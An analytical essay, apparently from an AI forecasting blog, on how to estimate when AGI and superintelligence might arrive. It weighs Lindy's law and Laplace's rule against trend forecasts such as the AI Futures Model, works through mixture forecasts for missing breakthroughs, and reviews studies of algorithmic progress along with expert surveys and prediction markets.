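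He then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb under which something that has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again. If *t* years have passed since the last advance of some size, the chance of no comparable advance in the next *s* years is

*t* / (*t* + *s*)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026. The chance of no equally important advance in the next three years is 9/(9+3), or 75%, so the chance of at least one is 25%. That chance rises to 50% within nine years and 75% within 27. For an advance as big as deep learning, which was 16 years old in 2026, the chance is 25% within about five years and 50% within 16.

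Alexander points out that three to five years is about how long people who expect language models to suffice think AGI will take. Needing a new paradigm is therefore no reason to dismiss AGI as a distant problem. The formula supports this modest conclusion if its assumptions hold, but it also leaves a 25% chance that nothing as important as the transformer appears before 2053.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a companion essay on Astral Codex Ten, explains the rule with geysers. If a sign says that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour would be an astonishing coincidence. If the sign says ten minutes ago, one within the hour is quite likely. The essay recommends the rule only as a default for people who treat AI as a black box, and it acknowledges uncertainty about what the underlying probability distribution means for AI.

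### Why the formula works, and when it fails

In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) shows how the formula can follow from not knowing how often advances arrive. Suppose they arrive at a constant rate *k*, and every value of *k* from 0 up to some maximum *K* is equally likely. The chance of waiting *t* years without an advance is the average of e^(−*kt*) over those values, which for long waits is close to 1/(*Kt*). Dividing the chance of waiting *t* + *s* years by the chance of waiting *t* years therefore gives about *t*/(*t* + *s*), the chance that a wait of *t* years will last at least *s* more. The formula doesn't require the rate to fall over time, because a long wait is evidence that the rate was low from the start.

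Ord also shows that Laplace's rule is the same idea with separate trials in place of continuous time. In Davidson's terms, the chance of no success in the next *s* years is

(*t* + 1/*f* − 1) / (*t* + *s* + 1/*f* − 1)

which approaches Lindy's law when *t* is much larger than 1/*f*. In other words, the rule is a good approximation once the wait has gone on far longer than anyone expected. Davidson gives the example of a building that has stood for a month. Nobody should guess that it will stand for only one more, because buildings usually last for decades.

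Nine years is not a long time to wait for another advance like the transformer. A forecaster who would have given such an advance a 10% chance in the first year should use *f* = 1/10. The chance of seeing one then reaches 25% after six years instead of three, and 50% after 18 instead of nine. Lindy's law is an upper bound on the wait, as Alexander calls it, only if his reasons for expecting faster progress outweigh this effect.

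The physicist Carlton Caves criticizes the rule more broadly in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008). He is responding to J. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist who had used the same formula to predict the lifespans of everything from Broadway plays to the human species. Caves argues that the formula is appropriate only when a forecaster can identify no natural time scale. In 1999 he found six dogs over ten years old and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its age. The formula gives each dog a 50% chance of living that long, and Caves offered two-to-one odds. Gott refused, and all six dogs had died by 2008.

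Baseball is a closer parallel to waiting for a discovery. In 1996 the Chicago White Sox had not won the World Series since 1917, so the formula put their chance of winning by 2005 at 10%. Assuming that each of the 30 teams had an equal chance every year would have put it at 26%. Their win in 2005 proves little by itself, but the second method takes into account the number of teams, which is relevant information missing from the formula.

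A doctorate in AI takes about five years, and companies release new models every few months. These time scales suggest that an advance is unlikely to need centuries of further work once somebody has the right idea, but they are little help in estimating how long it takes to have the idea. Lindy's law, which predicts that something will last about as long again as it already has, is therefore more defensible for the wait for a missing concept than for the life of a dog, because dogs have a known typical lifespan.

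Gott tested his method on the 44 plays running in New York on the day his paper appeared. All 42 that had closed by 2016 did so within his 95% ranges. But those ranges are very wide, from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times it. For the wait until the next transformer, the range would be 12 weeks to 351 years.

### When to start the clock

Lindy's law has only one input, the time already spent waiting, so everything depends on which event starts the clock. The choices below all treat 2026 as the present:

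| Waiting for | Clock starts | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 10 years | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI itself | 1956 | 4% | 13% | 2096 |
| A cure for catastrophic forgetting | 1989 | 8% | 21% | 2063 |
| An advance like deep learning | 2010 | 16% | 38% | 2042 |
| An advance like the transformer | 2017 | 25% | 53% | 2035 |
| An advance like reasoning models | 2024 | 60% | 83% | 2028 |

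The second row is the biggest problem for Alexander's argument. If the missing step is learning on the job and retaining it, the wait for it arguably began when researchers described catastrophic forgetting, rather than when Google introduced the transformer. Counting from then, the chance of a breakthrough within three years falls from 25% to 8%.

The latest breakthrough may also have gone unrecognised. People recognised the transformer's full importance only years after its invention. In 2019 a forecaster would probably have counted from deep learning and given the next comparable advance an even chance by 2028, although the transformer already existed. Some paper from 2025 may turn out to be as important, in which case nine years is the wrong number.

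Start dates matter less in Davidson's model because a low first-trial probability limits the effect of past failures. As an extreme case, he counted from 5000 BC, reasoning that people have always wanted to automate their work. Counting every year equally cut the forecast for 2036 to about 0.2%. But technology advanced very slowly in the ancient world, and when he weighted each year by its technological progress, the period before 1956 counted as only 139 years. The forecast was then 3%, not far below the original 4%.

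### Lists that contain only successes

Alexander's list includes only the discoveries that led to today's language models. It omits the rule-based expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which many people at the time considered a breakthrough. It also omits backpropagation, the method of training multi-layer networks that became popular in 1986. Adding backpropagation would cut the longest gap from 43 years to 24. A researcher in a different tradition could draw up an equally sensible list with different gaps.

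The last three gaps on the list are seven, five and two years. This could mean that breakthroughs are coming faster, or only that recent advances are easier to remember. Training chatbots on human feedback was important, but people in 2050 may no longer rank it with the transformer.

Davidson's 11 goals have a similar bias because all of them were achieved, while other goals that scientists have pursued, such as cheap power from nuclear fusion, have not been. Their median of 75 years therefore understates how long a new goal is likely to take. Davidson acknowledges this bias and tries to correct for it, but the correction is guesswork unless somebody lists ambitious goals from, say, 1920 and tracks them all, including the failures. He suggests almost exactly this as future research.

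### More researchers, harder ideas

The obvious objection to Alexander is that researchers find the easy ideas first. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues published the best-known evidence for this in 2020. Chip density had kept doubling at a steady pace for decades, but by then each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They estimated that research effort across the American economy has to double every 13 years to keep income per person growing at the same rate.

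Alexander replies that fields also gain researchers, and that the two effects usually cancel, so the time between advances stays about the same. This is consistent with what Bloom and his colleagues found for chips. Alexander adds that the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace for a science, and he expects even faster growth once AI systems can contribute to the research.

The effect of growing research effort depends on how much each extra year of research raises the chance of a solution. Suppose effort on catastrophic forgetting has grown by 11% a year since 1989, in line with AI research as a whole. If every researcher-year is equally likely to produce the solution, Lindy's law should apply to effort instead of time, giving a 50% chance of a solution by the time total effort doubles. That takes about six and a half years, so the chance reaches 50% by 2033. But if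 each *doubling* of total effort is equally likely to produce the solution, steady growth only keeps the number of trials per year constant, and the chance doesn't reach 50% until 2063.

Davidson prefers the second assumption. Under the first, a forecaster would stay just as confident of a breakthrough in the next year even after a thousand years of growing effort and constant failure. The second also fits the economic evidence better. Under it, fast growth in the number of researchers still raises the chance of a breakthrough, which is why counting researchers doubled his forecast. If that number levelled off, the yearly chance would start to fall. A sudden supply of artificial researchers would raise that chance, to the extent that they can do the relevant work.

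### What mathematics suggests about changing rates

The research group AI Impacts derived the 1/170 figure for conjectures from how long notable conjectures, not selected for difficulty, had stayed open. At that rate, about 45% of open conjectures would be resolved within a century, and half within almost 120 years. Davidson considers this his best data but his least relevant comparison, because building AGI has little in common with proving a theorem.

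That rate almost certainly no longer holds. In 2026, AI helped settle at least four famous problems: the unit distance conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture, the cycle double cover conjecture and the invariant subspace problem. At a rate of 1/170 a year, there would have to be about 680 equally famous open problems for us to expect four solutions in one year, and there are far fewer. The new rate is harder to estimate, because that would require a list of conjectures drawn up in advance, so that the ones AI failed to settle are also counted.

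This is a problem for any method that assumes a constant rate. The time these problems went unsolved while people worked on them without AI is weak evidence of how long the remaining ones will last. If the search for new ideas in AI has changed in the same way, a forecaster should count the years without success from when the change happened. For example, taking *f* as 1/170 and counting from 1956 gives a 4% chance of success in the ten years after 2026. If AI has made success in any given year ten times as likely, and the count starts in 2026, the chance is 38%. Nobody has shown that AI has had an effect that large on the search for a new paradigm, where no proof checker can confirm a good idea. But the forecast depends more on whether the forecaster thinks it has than on any other input.

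### Whether the next breakthrough would be the right one

An advance as important as the transformer might not supply whatever AI is missing. It could make models ten times cheaper and leave them no better at learning on the job. Suppose each such advance has a chance *q* of being the right one. The right advance then arrives at *q* times the overall rate, and the chance of not seeing it within *s* years becomes

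*t* / (*t* + *qs*)

If *q* is one in three, the chance of the right advance within three years falls from 25% to 10%, and the time needed for a 50% chance rises from nine years to 27. Needing more than one advance also lowers the chance. Under the same assumptions, the chance of at least two transformer-sized advances within nine years is 25%, compared with 50% for at least one.

One reason to expect a fairly high *q* is that researchers choose what to work on. If language models stall because they cannot learn continually, thousands of people will turn to that problem. Alexander expects companies to stick with language models while scaling them still works. If it stops working, he expects them to spend a few confused months trying alternatives they already have, until one succeeds. Progress would then resume from where it stopped, at about the same speed.

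If he is right about how companies behave, however, Lindy's law is a poor guide to how hard the next paradigm is to find. The transformer may have lasted nine years because few people needed to replace it, and the search might succeed quickly once it begins in earnest. But some well-funded people, including Yann LeCun and David Silver, are already searching.

Part of Alexander's claim that progress would resume where it stopped is that a new paradigm could be scaled up quickly. He attributes most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT to building larger systems, and companies now have the data centres to skip that stage. This is plausible for a method that uses the same chips and data, but less so for one that has to learn from robots or from months of work in a real office. He also lists training on human feedback as a separate landmark of 2022, so those five years included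 another discovery as well as more computing power.

The second part, that a replacement will be ready when the old method runs out, has a counterexample in Alexander's companion essay. The airspeed record rose for decades as engineers moved from propellers to successive kinds of jet engine, then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because no government or company wanted a faster aircraft enough to pay for one. AI companies have a much stronger incentive to continue. But people who believed in multi-layer networks were motivated throughout the years from 1967 to 2010, and modern deep learning still took that long to arrive. They lacked fast enough computers, large enough datasets and several ideas about training, and today's companies can be sure of having only the first two.

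## Combining trend forecasts with the chance that a new idea is needed

Davidson and Alexander estimated how often breakthroughs come, using little information about what AI can already do. Most detailed forecasts of advanced AI instead extend a trend in measured ability, without giving breakthroughs a separate probability. A forecaster can combine the two approaches in a mixture forecast, which uses the trend alone for the case where AI needs no new idea and adds time for a breakthrough for the case where it does.

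### What a trend forecast assumes

A trend forecast needs a measure of ability, a growth rate and a level that counts as success. For example, the strongest models can finish software tasks that take an expert about 40 hours, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A task that takes a working year, or about 2,000 hours, is 50 times as long, which is 5.6 doublings. Models would reach that length in about 20 months if the trend continued.

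The trend depends on breakthroughs, although this calculation does not include them. Part of the past growth came from the reasoning models of 2024. Someone extending the trend in 2023 could assume that something would keep the growth going without predicting reasoning models. Extending it today similarly assumes that future ideas will arrive about as fast as past ones and help about as much.

This assumption is safer if progress comes from many small ideas. If an average of about 100 small improvements arrive independently every five years, the actual number will be between 80 and 120 about 95% of the time, so the trend will be fairly smooth. If progress instead depends on large ideas that arrive once every five years on average, there is a 37% chance that none arrives in the next five years and a 26% chance that at least two do.

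A trend can also continue without AI gaining the ability it lacks. A model can complete a programming task with full instructions without remembering what it learned on last month's job. The length of tasks that models can complete could therefore keep doubling while continual learning remained unsolved, and the gap would show only when companies tried to replace an experienced employee with AI.

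### Estimating algorithmic progress from 231 models

Researchers have tried to measure how much of AI's progress comes from better algorithms. The best-known estimate is by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023 and recorded each one's size, its amount of training data and its error at predicting standard texts. They then fitted a formula of this form:

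error = *A* / (effective size)^α + *B* / (effective data)^β

Effective size is the number of weights multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the year of publication, and effective data is calculated the same way. If a 2020 model beats a 2016 model of the same size trained on the same amount of data, the formula attributes the difference to better algorithms.

The computation needed to reach a given error halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Over nine years, that amounts to a 22,000-fold reduction. Companies also increased the computation they used about a million-fold, so scale contributed more than algorithms.

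Ho and colleagues separately estimated that switching to the transformer was worth about 7.2 times as much computation, with a confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7. The central estimate equals nearly two years of ordinary progress, or 20% of the algorithmic gain if each doubling counts equally. This suggests that the transformer was only one contribution among many, but the formula assumes that algorithms improve smoothly, so it cannot show whether the other 80% came from hundreds of small changes or a few more jumps.

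### Testing the improvements one at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the 22,000-fold saving by experiment. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same error. Most of the newer versions saved less than half the computation. Together, the improvements they tested, including the transformer itself, made training only 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the recurrent network that was standard before the transformer. This is less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate savings, because some improvements partly duplicate each other.

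The researchers then compared the designs at different sizes. To reach one level of error, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer. To reach a lower level, it needed 29 times as much. The advantage of the transformer therefore grows with scale. Extending this pattern to the computing budgets of 2023 gave the following breakdown:

| Change between 2012 and 2023 | Computation saved | Share of total gain |
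|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Other changes | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All changes | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The shares again count each doubling equally. The second row refers to a correction in 2022. Developers had been following advice to spend most of their extra computation on larger models, until DeepMind researchers showed that the amount of data should grow as fast as model size.

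By these figures, two changes produced 88% of the gain. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress comes in jumps more than smooth trends suggest, and that future progress may also depend on finding new architectures. They cite the scenario *AI 2027* as one of the forecasts that assume smooth gains.

Their results also show how a trend can give the impression of steady invention. Suppose companies keep training the same kind of transformer with ever larger budgets. Its efficiency relative to the LSTM rises by about 63% a year, or 130-fold in a decade, but its efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer does not rise. A forecaster who extended the first trend would be counting on future ideas, even though the growth came entirely from spending more on an old one. If spending levelled off, this kind of algorithmic progress would stop too.

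The study's main weakness is that it extrapolates from small models. The largest had 29 million weights, thousands of times fewer than the leading models of 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference in scaling 25% larger or smaller, the two big changes still accounted for most of the gain. But the total saving they found is only about a seventh of what Ho and colleagues estimated, and they did not test improvements in training data.

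Better data might fill much of that gap. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model designs and datasets from different years. The designs ranged from GPT-2 to a recent open model. The datasets ranged from about 9 billion tokens of web pages linked by Reddit users to much larger collections filtered by a trained program. They write that a naive reading of their result is that most of the progress between 2019 and 2024 came from better data. If so, the trend may reflect years of careful data selection and cleaning more than new algorithms. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change estimates of software progress almost tenfold.

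### Whether the studies support a smooth trend

In the DeepMind report, Genewein and colleagues take the opposite view from Gundlach and colleagues, attributing efficiency gains largely to many incremental changes. They cite an estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year for recent models. The causes are hard to separate because companies usually adopt new algorithms and larger budgets at the same time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tries to separate them by comparing models built with the same training recipe, but describes its estimates as highly uncertain.

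The answer also depends on which models a researcher studies. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) compares Llama 2 with GPT-4.5, which used about 5,000 times as much computation, and finds that scale alone would predict a larger improvement than the one observed. But the computation required by the smallest models able to reach a modest score fell about 50-fold. Improvements shared across the industry and methods specific to one company contributed about equally to that reduction.

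Efficiency also doesn't capture all of an idea's value. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the original transformer could in principle read texts of any length, but long ones needed so much memory that the chips could do little useful work. A change in 2019 made long texts practical but reduced quality somewhat, and later changes recovered most of the loss. Measured at a fixed text length, the 2019 change looks like a step backwards, even though agents now depend on long contexts.

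For pretraining up to 2023, the experiments are better evidence than the fitted formula because they tested individual changes. They suggest that progress came from a few large ideas whose benefits grew with scale. They don't cover training with rewards, which has produced much of the progress since. However, Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, which looks like another jump. A forecaster should therefore trust a trend more over the next year or two, while companies are still scaling up known ideas, than over the next ten years.

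### How the AI Futures Model works

The most detailed trend forecast is the *AI Futures Model* from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*. It simulates AI development many times under different assumptions, some based on data and others on the forecasters' judgement. The December 2025 version has three stages.

The model first predicts when an "automated coder" could replace a company's whole programming staff. It starts from METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. In the model, this trend slows if computing power or staff grow more slowly, and accelerates if AI speeds up research or each further doubling gets easier.

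The second stage runs from the automated coder to a "superhuman AI researcher", which matches the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments and makes human researchers unnecessary. The length of this stage depends on how good AI's judgement is when coding is automated, how quickly it improves, and how much research still has to wait for computing power.

In the last stage, AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence. The AI Futures Project defines a superintelligence as an AI that surpasses the best humans by twice as much as the best humans surpass the median professional, in nearly every kind of cognitive work. How quickly AI gets there depends on whether its judgement improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

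Suppose the first doubling of research speed takes 12 months. If each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, the next two take 8.4 and 5.9 months, and even an endless series would finish within 40 months. If each takes 1.2 times as long, the next two take 14.4 and 17.3 months, and progress keeps slowing. The slower case was the model's median, assuming that only research judgement improved. Doublings got faster in 38% of simulations.

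None of these stages represents a missing breakthrough separately. The model assumes that software improves continuously with research effort, so a new paradigm counts as more of the same progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, raised the possibility of including a yearly chance that a new paradigm changes the slope of the trend. A mixture forecast can do something similar.

### How its authors adjusted the results

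The forecasters adjust the model's output using their own judgment. With Eli Lifland's assumptions, the model gave late 2030 as the median date for an automated coder. He set his own median at mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes or omissions and because a shortage of good training data might slow progress. The model gave a 90% chance of an automated coder by 2062, and he moved that date much further, to 2085. This pattern makes sense if an obstacle may or may not exist, because that possibility has a modest effect on the median but could mean a very long delay.

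Lifland adjusted the time between the automated coder and superintelligence in the opposite direction. He raised the chance of it taking less than three years, from 43% to 60%, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and manufacturing.

Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasts in August 2026, adjusted the probabilities directly. The model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought these probabilities were too confident and reduced them to 60% and 80%. His adjustment is roughly equivalent to adding an 11% to 14% chance of an obstacle that the model omits and that would last past both dates.

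Kokotajlo is generally unimpressed by claims about what current methods cannot do, because AI has overcome so many supposed limits. But he finds continual learning and data efficiency especially plausible as limitations. He would not be very surprised if progress so far had covered only a small fraction of the distance to human level, though he also thinks either problem might be solved within a few years.

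He is not sure that AI needs either ability to automate AI research. A model could draw on the experience of every deployed copy to compensate for learning inefficiently, and it could use large file systems and frequent retraining instead of learning continually. Once research accelerated, he expects paradigm shifts would soon follow. If he is right, the need for a new idea would delay superintelligence much less than the idea's difficulty for human researchers suggests. In December 2025, he still saw a 6% chance that AGI would not exist by the end of 2050.

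### How the forecasts changed in 2026

Both men brought their forecasts forward during 2026. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributed the change mostly to faster growth in task lengths. The August figures come from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

| Median date for an automated coder | December 2025 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
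|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 |

By August, the model could also start from AI companies' revenue or from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast and that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months. He thought an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. On those estimates, the gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. The forecasters weighted the three methods and combined their results.

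That is already a mixture forecast, but all three of its parts are trends. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because the three methods gave similar dates. Their agreement is some protection against a mistake in one measure. It is much weaker evidence that AI needs no new idea, because all three trends could depend on the same causes and fail together.

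The largest change came in November, after METR studied the pace of research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR spent 11 weeks on the study and interviewed about 15 employees. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the explanation for the doubled pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

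Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speedup by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. The forecasters therefore kept only the simulations that matched the new estimate. In those, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

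All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will arrive before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks their forecasts have moved in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

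The new forecast relies heavily on one uncertain measurement. Lorica notes that METR's estimate of the overall speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. METR acknowledges that many of the results Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

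A surprising result is also evidence against the model that gave it a low probability. Suppose a forecaster had given the model an 80% chance of being broadly right, and a rival model 20%. If the first model gave the November result a 4% chance and the rival gave it 30%, the probability that the first model is right falls to 35%. Keeping only the simulations that match the result does not make this correction, because they all come from the same model. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

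The November evidence is more informative about how quickly AI could find a missing idea than about whether one is missing. Anthropic's research could double in speed on well-defined tasks while its models still lacked continual learning. In a mixture forecast, faster research should mainly raise the rate at which new ideas are expected to arrive. It should change the probability that AI needs a new idea only to the extent that progress continues in areas where the missing ability would matter.

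### Whether a paradigm shift can have a probability

Genewein and colleagues would object to giving new ideas an arrival rate, since they consider paradigm shifts and their effects nearly impossible to predict. They also warn that when growth is exponential or faster, small uncertainties grow so quickly that a median date may be of little use for decisions. They think AI's current pace could last at least until the end of the decade, but current methods could equally reach their limits by then.

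Their objection is a good reason to distrust a precise number, but a forecaster who leaves out paradigm shifts still makes an assumption about them. Forecasters who use the trend alone assume that no new idea is needed, and those who dismiss superintelligence because it needs a new idea assume that one will almost certainly not be found. A mixture forecast makes these assumptions explicit, and trying several probabilities shows how much the answer depends on them.

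### A worked mixture forecast

Transformer reported that Demis Hassabis sees a roughly 50% chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas. His estimate doesn't include a date, so using it to forecast when AGI will arrive also requires an estimate of how often such ideas are found.

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the probability of superintelligence within ten years. She gives a 50% chance that it needs no new idea, 30% that it needs one and 20% that it needs two. If it needs two, the search for the second starts only after someone has found the first. Each idea arrives at a rate of 0.1 a year, which means an average wait of ten years. She also gives an 80% chance that all the remaining work, such as building data centres and training the system, will be finished in time.

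These numbers are illustrative. Only the first 50% is based on a published estimate, and Hassabis was talking about AGI, so the figure for superintelligence could be less favourable.

At a constant rate *r*, the chance that one idea arrives within *t* years is 1 − e^(−*rt*). The chance that two arrive in sequence is 1 − e^(−*rt*)(1 + *rt*). Here *rt* is 0.1 × 10 = 1, which gives:

| Ideas needed | Probability | Chance of finding them in ten years | Product |
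|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| One | 30% | 63% | 19% |
| Two in sequence | 20% | 26% | 5% |
| Total | 100% | | 74% |

There is therefore a 74% chance that no necessary idea is still missing after ten years. Multiplying this by the 80% chance for the remaining work gives a final forecast of 59%.

If AI doubles the rate at which new ideas arrive, to 0.2 a year, the forecast rises to 70%. If the rate stays at 0.1 but the forecaster is more sceptical of current methods, she might put the chance that no new idea is needed at 20%, that one is needed at 40% and that two are needed at 40%. The forecast then falls to 45%, so she can think it 80% likely that superintelligence needs a breakthrough and still give it almost an even chance of arriving within ten years.

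### What the example leaves out

The example's most important omission is the time it takes to develop an idea. It treats an idea from the last month of the tenth year as if a company could use it immediately. ChatGPT came out five years after the transformer. If the last missing idea also needed five years of development, it would have to arrive in the first five years. The chance of that is 39% if one idea is missing and 9% if two are, which lowers the forecast from 59% to 51%. The more sceptical forecaster's estimate falls from 45% to 31%.

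Five years could be too long for an idea that works in existing data centres, or too short for one that needs robots. The 80% for the remaining work is also fixed, whether the last idea arrives in the first year or the ninth. A more careful forecast would lower it for later arrivals.

The forecaster may also be unsure of the arrival rate. If she considers 0.02 and 0.18 equally likely, as in the earlier example with three breakthroughs, the chance of finding one idea in ten years drops from 63% to 51%, and the chance of finding two rises from 26% to 28%. The overall forecast falls only from 59% to 57%.

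The inputs also depend on one another, since AI that is good at research would shorten both the search and the work that follows. But if superintelligence turns out to need two ideas, the problem is probably harder than expected, and each idea may take longer to find. The example uses the same rate in both cases.

Finally, it is hard to decide what counts as a new idea. Past trends already include the gains from advances such as reasoning models. If the forecaster takes the 80% from a trend that assumes more such advances, she should not also count them as missing ideas, because she would then count the same delay twice. The separate wait should cover only an idea that would not be expected at the usual pace of progress.

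### Which inputs matter most

The relative importance of the inputs depends on how likely the forecaster thinks it is that AI needs a new idea. The table below changes one input at a time for both sets of probabilities:

| Change | 50% chance that no idea is needed | 20% chance that no idea is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 59% | 45% |
| Arrival rate doubled | 70% | 63% |
| Arrival rate halved | 51% | 31% |
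| Five years to develop the last idea | 51% | 31% |
| Remaining work 60% likely to finish in time | 45% | 34% |

With the first set of probabilities, the forecast must be between 40% and 80% whatever the arrival rate. The minimum is 40% because there is a 50% chance that no new idea is needed, and the remaining work has an 80% chance of finishing in time. A forecaster with these probabilities has as much reason to study chips, electricity and training data as to study breakthroughs. With the second set, the range is 16% to 80%, so the arrival rate and development time matter much more.

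The probability that superintelligence needs no new idea should also change as time passes. Suppose a forecaster starts with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% that it needs zero, one or two new ideas, and gives the remaining work a 60% chance of being completed within five years once every necessary idea has arrived. If five years pass without superintelligence, the probability that it needed no new idea falls from 50% to 32%, and the probability that it needed two rises from 20% to 31%. Other evidence could change her forecast sooner. If a leading model kept improving over months of work without any change to its weights, she would have good reason to raise the probability that no new method of continual learning is needed.

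## What forecasters say about the missing steps, and how such forecasts have done

A mixture forecast needs a probability that AI requires a new idea and an estimate of how soon somebody will find it. Surveys and prediction markets provide figures for both, but these depend heavily on who answered and how the question was worded. Technology forecasters have also long made large errors, predicting some advances too late and others too early.

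### Whether scaling will be enough

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a society of AI researchers, asked people in the field whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% called this unlikely or very unlikely. AAAI published the survey in March 2025 with a report by a panel of 24 researchers, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025).

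Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked in academia, so the group did not closely resemble the people who build the largest models. Respondents also chose which of the report's topics to answer questions about. According to AAAI (2025), only 31% answered the questions on robots and other AI with a body, and 36% answered the questions for the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If the questions on AGI drew a similar share, the 76% figure is based on roughly 150 to 170 people with a particular interest in the subject.

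The question also had no deadline, so a researcher who expected someone to solve continual learning in 2027 and build AGI in 2029 would have given the same answer as one who thought AGI was a century away. Respondents had to decide for themselves whether "current approaches" included reasoning models such as o1, which were only months old. The survey is therefore fair evidence that academics doubted that bigger versions of 2024's systems would be enough, but almost no evidence about how long the missing parts would take to develop.

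Traders on prediction markets seem to think that AGI needs new ideas and that they will come soon. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, which collects prices from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, gave a 57% chance of AGI before 2031 on 26 June 2026. It gave a 19% chance that "tweaking" current language models would lead to AGI by about the same date. If both prices are right, tweaking accounts for only a third of the cases in which AGI arrives by then. Traders also gave a 78% chance that the first AGI would rely mainly on deep learning, so many presumably expect the new ideas to come from within that field. The three markets have different traders and may define AGI differently, so the comparison is rough. Still, traders appear less confident that current methods are enough than Hassabis, who puts the chance at roughly 50%.

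### When expert panels expect AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports answers from April and May 2026.

LEAP defines AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

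Experts gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100, and their dates, including the median of 2050, assume that it does. Their overall chance of AGI is therefore about 40% by 2050 (0.80 × 0.50) and 60% by 2065, reaching 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the institute took the median of each answer separately. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047.

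The panel also predicted the length of the software tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert needs. When the survey opened, the best model could complete tasks of 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but before the survey closed, METR had already published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

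The same experts did not expect task length to reach eight hours until 2030. Their 2026 forecast implies that task length doubles about every seven months until then, while their 2030 forecast implies that each later doubling takes more than two years. Someone who expects AI to run into a missing breakthrough could defend such a slowdown. If the experts did not expect that, they most likely did not check whether their two forecasts were consistent.

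The wording of a question can affect forecasts more than evidence does. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues (2025) surveyed AI researchers in 2023. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for full automation of labour. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the median in a similar survey in 2022. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the gap between the 2047 and 2116 dates to the time companies need to adopt a technology. They add that framing one definition differently can move the estimate by 10 to 15 years.

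### What traders expect on continual learning

On Manifold, where people bet play money, the question *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?* stood at 40% in October 2025. By late June 2026, AI Digest listed a question with the same subject and deadline at 17%. The shorter time left, rather than a loss of confidence, explains nearly all of the drop. If the chance of a breakthrough were the same each month, a 40% chance over the 14 and a half months from October would imply about a 20% chance over the last six.

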